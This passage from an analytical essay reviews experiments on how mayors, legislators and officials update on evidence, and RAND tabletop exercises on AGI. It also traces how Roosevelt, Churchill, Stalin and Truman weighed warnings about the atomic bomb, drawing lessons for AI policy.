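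Industry access is the hardest account to judge, because executives and leaders who already agree with each other tend to meet. A president's dinner with chief executives fits the industry account and the conviction account equally well. To tell them apart, a historian has to know what the president thought before meeting the executives.

A change of leader is the most useful moment for studying the link between belief and action. The rivalry with China stays the same while the leader's beliefs change, so if the incentive account is right, policy should stay much the same. When Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025, he immediately repealed Biden's main order on AI, which fits the conviction account. But as of March, according to Buchanan, he had left in place both Biden's memorandum on AI and national security and his order to speed up data-centre construction. That July, Trump replaced the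 data-centre order with his own, which was also meant to speed up construction.

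## Do officials and politicians change their minds when shown evidence?

Economists and political scientists have run several controlled experiments on mayors, legislators and officials, though nobody has run one on presidents. These experiments are a good test of whether people in power change their minds when shown evidence or interpret it to fit what they already think. To judge the results, it helps to know how much a piece of evidence should change someone's beliefs.

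### How much a leader should update

Suppose a president thinks there is a 5% chance of transformative AI within five years. That starting probability is her prior, and changing it in response to evidence is called updating. A scientific panel now warns her that transformative AI is coming. She believes that an honest panel would give such a warning 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The warning is therefore four times likelier if the claim is true. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is simple:

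new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 19, or 4 chances in 23, which is about 17%.

Now suppose she distrusts the panel and thinks there is an even chance that its members want research money and would give the warning whether or not the claim is true. She should then expect to hear the warning 90% of the time if the claim is true (halfway between 80% and 100%) and 60% of the time if it is false (halfway between 20% and 100%). The ratio drops from 4 to 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 19, and her probability rises only to about 7%.

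A leader who barely reacts to a warning may therefore be reasoning well, given a low opinion of its source. Distrust also makes persuasion slow. Three independent warnings with a ratio of 4 would take this president past 50%, but she would need eight with a ratio of 1.5.

### Mayors and aid officials

The most encouraging results for the evidence account come from two experiments that Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran at conferences for local politicians in Brazil (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). The researchers compare the mayors to heads of state because mayors are directly elected and have a lot of personal power over policy.

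In one experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn what a trial of a similar programme had found. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, and more for the results of larger trials. After seeing a result, officials generally moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. The researchers found little sign that participants were twisting the results to protect their earlier views.

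The other experiment measured whether mayors acted on evidence. Researchers randomly chose about half of 1,818 mayors who were going to a convention in 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so being invited raised the chance by about four points on average.

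Hjort and colleagues concede that the mayors may have acted because they learned that the letters existed, or because the talk reminded them of unpaid taxes. A recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. Reminder letters are also cheap and bring in money, which makes them about the easiest policy to persuade a mayor to adopt, and few decisions about AI are that easy.

People who prepare evidence for leaders make mistakes of their own, according to Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, typically programme officers or mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. The survey concerned the size of an effect, for which the updating rule looks different:

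new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

Here k is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. For example, an official might expect a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points, then read a study that found 4. If the two estimates have equal variance, k is one half and she should move to 3. If the study's variance is three times hers, k is one quarter and she should move only to 2.5.

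Vivalt and Coville showed their respondents invented results that were better or worse than each had predicted, with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none. The respondents changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and they gave too little weight to the margins of error. Together these biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule implies, and to give a range of likely values 31% too narrow. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain, despite knowing less about the programmes.

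The Brazilian officials did not favour good news, so that bias may depend on the setting. Neglect of uncertainty looks more consistent, because Hjort and colleagues also found signs that officials reacted too little to sample size. It is also more worrying for AI, where forecasts of AGI have very wide margins of error. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like their respondents. If the official who summarises a forecast ignores its margin of error, the leader may never learn how uncertain it was. Changing how evidence is presented may be part of the remedy, since respondents came closer to updating their beliefs correctly when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent margins of error.

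### Politicians and their voters

Unlike the previous two studies, *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) used a subject on which political parties are bitterly divided. Danish politicians have argued for years about whether public bodies or private companies should provide public services, and 954 of the country's 2,445 city councillors agreed to take part in a survey about it.

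Some of the councillors saw a small table about two invented schools. At one, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not, while at the other, 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The first school has more satisfied parents, but the second performs better because a higher share of its parents are satisfied, 84% against 77%. When the schools were called A and B, about three quarters of councillors got this right, whatever their politics. Others saw the same numbers with the schools labelled public and private, and a parallel experiment used road maintenance instead of schools. With the labels on, 84–98% of the councillors whose views agreed most with the numbers read them correctly, compared with 38–61% of those whose views clashed most.

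The researchers had expected more evidence to help. In a further experiment, they showed councillors one, three or five rows of figures, all pointing the same way. The councillors' politics mattered more as the number of rows increased, although the effect was clear only when there were five rows and the private provider was the better one. This suggests that a longer report may not win over a sceptical minister. But the schools were fictitious and the councillors had nothing to lose by getting the answer wrong, so some may have answered from what they believed about real schools.

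Ordinary Danes misread the tables in a similar way. In another experiment, requiring people to justify their answers reduced bias among voters, but politicians were more resistant. Christensen and Moynihan suspect that this is because politicians get used to standing by their positions on the job. If strong political interest were the cause, politically interested voters should have resisted too, but their bias fell the most. Christensen and Moynihan did not design the experiment to settle this, and they call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, a leader may be harder to correct after thirty years in politics than she was at the start.

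*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared serving legislators with citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that the legislators were at least as prone to common errors of judgment. One task tested how they handled money already lost. In the scenario, a government had put $500 million into small-business loans and got back only $450 million or $300 million, and officials now wanted another $100 million. According to *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*, 84% of legislators voted to continue, against 71% of citizens.

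Two of the researchers saw the same habit in Donald Trump. Their 2018 Good Authority article, *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, quotes him asking Republican senators how they could fail to repeal Obamacare "after promising it for years". But politicians can lose votes by breaking a promise, so Trump's question may have been ordinary political calculation.

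The loan task is open to a similar objection. The officials in the story predicted that the extra $100 million would come back along with everything lost so far. Anyone who believed them should have voted yes, because the government would put in $100 million and get back at least $150 million. The legislators were also no more willing to continue when the earlier loss was larger. They may just have trusted official forecasts more than citizens did, which would be a different weakness and perhaps one more relevant to AI.

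There is stronger evidence that wording affects politicians' choices. Sheffer and colleagues asked 154 legislators to choose between a safe and a risky response to a disease outbreak. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 41% chose the risky response, compared with 80% when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Citizens shifted almost as much, from 36% to 71%. A president might therefore take bigger gambles on AI policy after a briefing on what the country will lose to China than after one that describes the same facts as gains.

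Voters are much easier to recruit than leaders, so researchers could use voters as stand-ins if the two groups reacted alike. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argued in 2022 that they mostly do. He collected 162 comparisons of how political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and officers, and ordinary people responded to the same experimental treatment. The two groups responded differently in only 19.

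Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result, that elites and the public respond similarly to experiments, survived many checks. But they also found that it may mean less than it seems to, because two groups that both fail to respond to a treatment will look alike. Of the 139 treatments they considered suitable, only 28 clearly affected the public and only 30 clearly affected elites. In 19 of the 30 that affected elites, the elites' response differed from the public's. That figure probably overstates the gap, because selecting treatments with strong elite responses also tends to select for differences. Even so, experiments on voters are an unreliable guide to what would persuade a president.

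### Cities that ignored their own trials

Governments can also fail to use evidence when nobody disputes it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up with 30 American cities that had helped run 73 trials of small changes to letters, emails and other messages between 2015 and 2019. Because the cities had taken part, distrust of outsiders should not have been much of a problem, but by 2021 they had adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases.

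The strength of the results made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had done nothing or made things worse. Experts polled by the researchers had expected 47% and 11%. Adoption depended much more on whether the city was already sending the message. Cities kept 67% of the changes tested on existing letters but adopted 12% of the new letters. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organisational inertia, because an improved version of an existing letter can go out with the next mailing, while someone has to take charge of sending a new one.

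With only 73 trials, the study could have missed a modest effect of evidence. It also measured what cities did, not what officials believed, so officials may have accepted the results and still done nothing. For AI, the findings suggest that a warning will have more effect if an existing programme can act on it. A president newly worried about AI-assisted hacking can expand a cyber-defence agency, but one worried about losing control of AI may have to create a new agency.

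### Exercises on AI itself

The richest material on how officials handle claims about AI comes from role-playing exercises. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series called "Day After AGI". Girven, a RAND staff member, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, and the total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. In a typical session, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the president's senior national security team. A facilitator playing the national security adviser presents a crisis in two stages, and the group recommends a response.

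*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which players had to judge whether two claims were credible. The players first learn from American intelligence that China has begun a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help. The players wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself. Those who cared most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who cared most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

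In RAND's exercise, players with the same information reached opposite recommendations. This may support the conviction account, but the players could also have agreed about the facts and disagreed about which danger was worse. RAND did not measure their beliefs before and after, so we can't tell from the exercise whether the intelligence changed anyone's mind.

Facts mattered more in another scenario, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times for *Infinite Potential*. A huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is behind it. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they badly wanted to know who was responsible. In the second stage they learned that it was uncontrolled AI agents. In a real crisis, a president might not get such a clear answer within a week, or might not believe it.

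*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had funded the company that made it. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model and had to rely on what the company chose to tell them. According to the industry account, companies gain influence through this kind of dependence, but here the organisers had written it into the scenario.

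These sessions help show what officials would ask for in a crisis, which is what RAND designed its series to do, but they are poor evidence about persuasion. The script assumes that powerful AI has arrived, so even a player who thinks AGI is a fantasy has to play along. Some of the participants are researchers or people from industry, and there is no comparison group. The donors to RAND's AGI centre include Open Philanthropy and other funders with an interest in AI risk, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten runs of a scenario about an AI-designed virus involved 119 people, but they were senior officials, analysts and specialists playing people more senior than themselves, so even this many participants provide little evidence about leaders.

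Exercises can reach people close to a leader. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a day of AI scenarios that the Canadian think tank held in 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister. The exercise brought the subject to people who brief the prime minister, but this does not show that it changed the prime minister's mind.

Intelligence Rising is an older game in which players run governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Governments in the games usually reacted late, and companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. These lessons rest on the recollections of the three facilitators, and one of the game's stated purposes is to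 raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The facilitators became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. They were learning partly from rules they had helped to write, so the games are weak evidence that the worry is justified.

The facilitators also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. If players struggle to adopt the convictions of the other party's president, an exercise cannot show much about how those convictions would affect a real president.

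Real briefings avoid this problem because the listeners speak for themselves. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, briefs British parliamentarians on the dangers and asks them to support its campaign publicly. But parliamentarians who accept a meeting may already be worried, and a backbencher risks little by adding their name to a statement. To show that its briefings change minds, ControlAI would need to invite a random half of a list of parliamentarians, as Hjort and colleagues did with mayors, and later compare how the two halves voted. Similarly, a single survey of legislators could measure how many hold a particular view on AGI, but not what persuaded them.

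### From mayors to presidents

The pattern in these experiments probably holds for presidents and prime ministers too. Evidence can change their minds on subjects their parties aren't fighting over, but they are likely to misread it on partisan ones. The sizes of the effects don't carry over. Brazilian mayors heard how well a policy had already worked elsewhere, but a president who hears about transformative AI hears a forecast of something no country has been through. There are no trial results to show her, so she has to rely more on her opinion of the forecaster.

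The experiments offer little evidence that high stakes make leaders more careful. Hjort and colleagues varied the reward for accurate predictions, which made no difference to participants' estimates. Sheffer and colleagues told some legislators that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted their answer on the loan programme. Of these, 81% voted to continue the programme, compared with 86% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, an imaginary election is much less serious than a decision that could start a war, and a president has staff to check her reasoning, whereas these legislators had to answer on the spot.

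A president's staff decide what she reads, and she has less time than a mayor to check the evidence behind their summaries. Most of the mayors invited to a 45-minute talk on a subject of direct use to them skipped it. A president is unlikely to sit through the technical evidence on AI, so the experiments closest to her situation may be those on the kind of officials who write the summaries.

A president also has less chance than a mayor to learn from her mistakes. A mayor who sends out reminder letters can see whether tax receipts rise and stop if they don't, but a president may face the arrival of transformative AI only once. She could ask her advisers for forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as which jobs next year's models will be able to do, and keep a record of who was right. That record would help her decide whether the source of a larger forecast deserved a likelihood ratio of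 4 or 1.5 before she had to act on it.

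## Does a warning need a trusted messenger? The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1950

The history of the atomic bomb helps show how much a leader's opinion of the messenger matters when the leader can't check the message. Between 1939 and 1950, Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill, Joseph Stalin and Harry Truman each had to decide how seriously to take claims about untested weapons. They heard similar claims from very different people, and many of the letters and memoranda survive.

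Late in 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms can split. Each split, or fission, releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other atoms. If this chain reaction spreads fast enough through a lump of uranium, the lump explodes. But more than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A uranium bomb needs the rare form, uranium-235, and enough of it in one piece to keep the reaction going. This amount is called the critical mass, and in 1939 nobody knew whether it was a kilogram or many tons.

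### Roosevelt and his friend, 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in the United States, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He went to Albert Einstein, and together they prepared a letter to Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. Einstein (1939) wrote in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* that uranium might become an important source of energy in the immediate future. He added that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, though such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. According to the Library of Congress (2020), he also urged Roosevelt to secure uranium ore, to appoint someone to deal with the physicists and, less directly, to help pay for their research.

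Szilard gave the letter to Alexander Sachs, an economist and a friend of the president. Sachs thought he was the right person to explain the science to Roosevelt. "No scientist could sell it to him," he said later, as quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). He insisted on explaining it in person because he believed public figures read too much to absorb another document. The outbreak of war delayed the meeting until 11 October. Sachs then gave Roosevelt his own summary, which began with power stations and medicine and turned to bombs only at the end. Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted to see that the Nazis "don't blow us up", and told an aide that this required action.

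Sachs had reason to overstate how persuasive he had been, but the president did act quickly. Eight days later, Roosevelt told Einstein that he had set up a board to investigate (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). This board, the Uranium Committee, first met on 21 October. By 1 November it had sent the president a report that mentioned an atomic bomb as a possibility and recommended buying 50 tons of uranium oxide, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the project. But the committee approved only $6,000 (*Einstein to Roosevelt, August 2, 1939*, 2015). Szilard recalled an army officer telling the scientists at the committee's meeting that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good.

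As the adviser account recommends, Sachs, a trusted friend, had got the president's attention and explained the matter in words he could follow, but the result was a committee with very little money. Little changed when Einstein wrote again in March 1940 and Sachs passed that letter on too. The weakness was probably in the message. Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, proposed stacking about 100 tons of graphite with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide to see whether a chain reaction would start, and admitted that nobody could forecast the result with any assurance. Even a president who believed every word would have learned only that a bomb might be possible, so a small research grant was a defensible response.

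### What ended the delay

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, estimated the critical mass of uranium-235. American and German scientists thought a bomb might need tons of it. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a kilogram would be enough, according to a review of Graham Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* in the London Review of Books. An aircraft could carry a bomb of that size, and *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* described it as "practically irresistible". Their figure was much too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, but it was a specific claim that governments could check.

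The British government set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, to check the warning. Their report, finished in the summer of 1941, estimated that about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It also estimated that a plant that could supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The MAUD Committee (1941) stated at the start of the report that its members had begun with more scepticism than belief, which makes their warning stronger evidence than the same warning from enthusiasts.

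The estimates were slow to reach anyone in Washington who would act on them. A copy of the Frisch-Peierls findings did not arrive in the United States until April 1941. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, received British reports and locked them in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew over from Britain in August 1941 to find out why nobody had replied. Briggs was acting as a gatekeeper, although he seems to have been more cautious about secrecy than hostile to the idea.

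Fortunately for the British, a draft of the report also went to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research. It reached him in July, a few days after a disappointing American study, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 9 October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt what the British had found. That was two days short of two years after Sachs's visit, and the time divides roughly as follows:

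| Period | Months | What Americans had to go on | Who could take it to Roosevelt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1939 to March 1940 | 5 | A possible chain reaction, but no reliable size for a bomb | Sachs |
| March 1940 to July 1941 | 16 | Very little, because few of them had seen the British calculation | Sachs, and Bush from June 1940 |
| July to October 1941 | 3 | MAUD's estimates of size, cost and time | Bush |

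Bush's access to the president can't have ended the delay by itself, because uranium remained a low priority after he began running defence research in June 1940. In 1941 he became head of a larger research office that reported directly to Roosevelt, an arrangement he had lobbied hard for, according to the Nuclear Museum. But his colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, had been urging him to shelve the uranium project until after the war. Conant changed his mind that September, when other scientists showed him plans for what he called "a definite, highly effective weapon" (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward*, 2014).

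The concrete estimates therefore seem to have mattered most, and they worked by persuading Roosevelt's advisers first. Once Bush was convinced, he reached the president within three months, whereas in the previous twenty-one months no estimate had persuaded anyone close to Roosevelt. The evidence account fits how the advisers were persuaded, while the adviser account fits how Roosevelt was, since he had no way of checking the physics. When Bush sent him the American scientists' own review in November, he offered to explain any part where "the mathematical language may need interpretation". In the covering letter, now at the National Security Archive, Bush called the review more conservative than the British report, perhaps because "some hard-headed engineers" had helped to write it.

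Roosevelt didn't commit to building a bomb at the October meeting. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he told Bush to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without further permission. The American review in November estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating the uranium at $50–100 million. It also warned that within a few years fission might become the predominant factor in military action (National Academy of Sciences, 1941).

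Roosevelt returned one of Bush's reports with a scribbled "OK", which historians have usually dated to 19 January 1942. The physicist Cameron Reed thinks the month could equally be June, when Bush asked for $85 million to build plants. Roosevelt certainly approved that plan in June. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argues on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that this decision set the United States apart, because several countries studied the bomb during the war but no other country tried to produce it.

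Roosevelt was preparing for war with Germany, so supporters of the incentive account can argue that he would have paid for a bomb whoever had asked. Fear of Germany certainly hurried him. In March 1942, Bush (1942) told him in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* that they might be in a race, but that he had no indication of how far the enemy had got and had taken no definite steps to find out. Two days later, Roosevelt (1942) answered in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* that time was "very much of the essence". The Germans never came close to a bomb, so the race that spurred Roosevelt and Bush existed mainly in their minds. But fear of Germany doesn't explain why Roosevelt moved in 1941 and not before, since he had already expressed that fear to Sachs in 1939.

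Historians still don't know what Roosevelt thought the bomb was for. He kept no diary and rarely explained himself. Wellerstein also points out that Bush would persuade Roosevelt to approve his ideas and then present them as Roosevelt's own, because people could argue with Bush but not with the president. Some of the wishes that documents attribute to Roosevelt may therefore have been his adviser's.

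### Churchill and "the Prof"

Churchill approved a British bomb on 30 August 1941. His scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, had summarised the MAUD report for him in a memorandum dated 27 August. Lindemann, an Oxford physicist whom Churchill called "the Prof", had been Churchill's friend since the 1920s. According to the historian Kevin Ruane (2022), he wrote Churchill more than 2,000 memos during the war, often in answer to the request "Prof 10 lines please".

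Lindemann told Churchill that the scientists put the odds at ten to one in favour of success within two years, but that he himself would bet on no better than even money. He still wanted to go ahead, because he thought it would be unforgivable to let Germany build the bomb first. Churchill gave lukewarm approval for a project of this size, replying that he was quite content with existing explosives but that the government "must not stand in the path of improvement". In 1945 Churchill wrote that without Lindemann he would not have put the full power of the state behind what was then a remote and speculative project.

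Churchill's next decision is even stronger evidence for the adviser account. In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or run it jointly. Lindemann opposed the idea because he thought that whichever country had the bomb could dictate terms to the world, and he wanted it to be Britain. Churchill, who usually answered Roosevelt at once, waited two months and sent an ambiguous reply. Ruane points out that most other government scientists thought Lindemann was too optimistic about what Britain could do alone, but Churchill did not consult them. By the time the British wanted a joint project, the Americans no longer needed an equal partner. Lindemann had persuaded Churchill as easily when Lindemann's judgment was poor as when it was good, which would be surprising if Churchill had been weighing the evidence himself.

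The conviction account offers another explanation for the original approval. Churchill had taken the idea of atomic weapons from his friend H. G. Wells, and in 1924 he asked in a magazine whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a town. Farmelo, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, judges that no other leader was so well prepared for nuclear weapons. But Churchill apparently gave them no thought for almost a year after the Battle of Britain in 1940, so his early interest did not make him act until Lindemann's summary arrived. Lindemann had also helped him write the 1924 article, which makes it hard to separate Lindemann's influence from Churchill's own convictions.

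### Niels Bohr's failure, 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, one of the most eminent in his field, had helped to explain fission. He escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and was astonished to learn in Britain how far work on the bomb had advanced. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and a dangerous arms race to follow. He proposed telling Stalin about the bomb before using it and starting talks with him about international control.

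Bohr's message reached both Roosevelt and Churchill. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge and friend of Roosevelt's, spoke to the president early in 1944 and reported that Roosevelt was impressed. Bohr then saw Churchill on 16 May. Finn Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* calls the meeting a disaster. Churchill was preparing for the Normandy landings, and the president of the Royal Society had warned that he might not understand Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb, blamed Lindemann (by then Lord Cherwell) for not preparing the prime minister. In lectures published by the New York Review of Books, he recalled that Churchill and Lindemann bickered and that Bohr could hardly speak. According to Physics World, Churchill asked Lindemann whether Bohr was talking about politics or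 physics, and thought the new weapon would merely be bigger than existing bombs.

Bohr tried again six days later, in writing (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944). He told Churchill that Roosevelt saw "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities" in the project. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

Roosevelt was far more welcoming. On 26 August he listened to Bohr, praised his ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill. But in mid-September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, he and Churchill agreed to *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the bomb and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he was not leaking information to the Russians. Churchill wrote to Lindemann that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Oppenheimer thought the two leaders had misunderstood Bohr, who had proposed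 a private approach to Stalin, not an announcement to the world.

A few days later Roosevelt questioned Bush and Lindemann about Bohr. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that the president was very disturbed about security. He wanted to know whether they trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had found out about the project. Both advisers vouched for Bohr. The next day Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret matters, as Bush told Conant in a memorandum of 23 September.

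Bohr's failure seems to support the adviser account, because his eminence could get him a meeting but not either leader's trust. Pyotr Kapitza, a physicist in Moscow, had sent him a friendly letter inviting him to the Soviet Union. Bohr showed his reply to British intelligence before sending it, but the contact still made him look suspicious. Frankfurter's help made things worse because, although he was a trusted friend, he was not cleared to know about the bomb.

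But messengers Roosevelt did trust had trouble conveying a similar message. Bush and Conant also wanted scientific exchange with all countries, including the Soviet Union, and hoped for international control. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) of 25 September, Bush recounted telling Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that an Anglo-American monopoly could drive Russia into a secret effort and lead to a clash perhaps twenty years later. Stimson largely agreed but was very pessimistic about getting the president to concentrate on the subject for long enough.

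The content of Bohr's advice seems to have hurt him as much as his reputation for indiscretion. At Quebec in 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed to tell nobody else about the bomb without each other's consent. Bush's warning in 1941 had given Roosevelt a reason to do something that already suited his aims, whereas Bohr was asking both leaders to give up a secret they valued. The conviction account explains their different responses better than the adviser account does. The two leaders may still have been right to refuse Bohr, because nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded to an honest approach.

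### Stalin and the spies

According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Stalin had found out about the MAUD project by September 1941, within weeks of Churchill approving it. He therefore did not need Bohr or anyone else to tell him about the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist whom the British had cleared for secret work, later passed Stalin technical details from inside the American project.

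Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, reached the same conclusion without access to secret intelligence. Early in 1942 he noticed that British and American physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so. Stalin's government approved a modest research programme that September. But Stalin was suspicious of foreign intelligence, and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, thought the West might have planted the atomic reports as disinformation. The programme remained short of uranium and staff for the rest of the war.

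When Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin only wished him luck. Truman assumed that Stalin hadn't understood, according to the journalist John Horgan in *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will*. But Wellerstein notes that Stalin had learned of the project years before Truman did. On 20 August, two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. The Soviets also kept seeking information, and that December Beria arranged for a Soviet physicist to question Bohr in Copenhagen. Bohr gave him only generalities, according to Physics World's *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr*.

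This appears to be the best case for the evidence account, because nearly four years of secret reports had led only to a small laboratory, while one explosion led to a national effort. Distrust of the messengers may explain why the reports had so little effect, which would favour the adviser account. The incentive account also explains the difference well. In September 1942 the Germans were fighting their way into Stalingrad, and a bomb that might take years to build was no help against them. By August 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the United States had shown that it could destroy a city with a single aircraft.

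Marshal Georgy Zhukov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin said at Potsdam, before Hiroshima, that the scientists would have to speed up. If he remembered correctly, the bombing of Hiroshima hastened a decision Stalin was already inclined to make. But the Soviet Union was in ruins in 1945 and could hardly afford the huge programme that followed. Stalin would probably not have accepted such a sacrifice so soon if he had still suspected that the bomb was a Western trick.

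### Truman and the first bombs

Truman was vice president for 82 days, and Roosevelt never told him about the bomb. Stimson mentioned a new explosive on the evening Roosevelt died, 12 April 1945, but he and Groves did not fully brief Truman until 25 April, at the White House. By then the production plants were running and the government had spent most of the project's $2 billion. Groves had told Roosevelt the previous December to expect a bomb in early August. The committee that would recommend Japanese cities as targets held its first meeting two days after the briefing.

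Truman also had to guess at Roosevelt's intentions. American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park agreement, so Stimson asked the British for one. Churchill's reply, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, included a photograph of the document. It showed that Roosevelt had been open to using the bomb against Japan, but only "after mature consideration" and with a warning that the bombing would be repeated until Japan surrendered.

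Truman was the kind of inexperienced president that Saunders worried about. Wellerstein argues in his book on Truman and the bomb, *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), that Truman's advisers gave him a partial and misleading picture. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Stimson's notes never indicate that he told Truman civilians would die, and a sample announcement shown to Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as a target. Stimson had persuaded Truman to spare Kyoto. As Horgan summarises the argument, Truman took that decision to mean that the bombs would fall on military bases, and the deaths of tens of thousands of civilians shocked him.

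Stimson's notes may leave out something he said, but Truman's diary supports Wellerstein. On 25 July Truman wrote that the target would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children. If he believed that, he approved the bombing without understanding what it would do, and the adviser account fits very well.

According to the incentive account, better advice would have made little difference, because any president with a new weapon and a costly war to end would have used it. Wellerstein suspects that Roosevelt would have dropped the bomb on Japan, but is less sure that he would have chosen the same targets, timing and surrender terms, partly because Roosevelt had followed the project from the beginning and often overruled Bush on dealings with the British. Incentives may therefore explain why the United States used the bomb, while Truman's dependence on his advisers may explain the targets,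 timing and terms it chose.

### The hydrogen bomb

Truman came out of the war with a strong dislike of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman* describes his strong anti-nuclear efforts after 1945. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) explains that the book traces how Truman's thinking about the bomb evolved over his whole presidency. His next major decision about a new weapon is therefore a good test of whether a leader's beliefs determine what he does.

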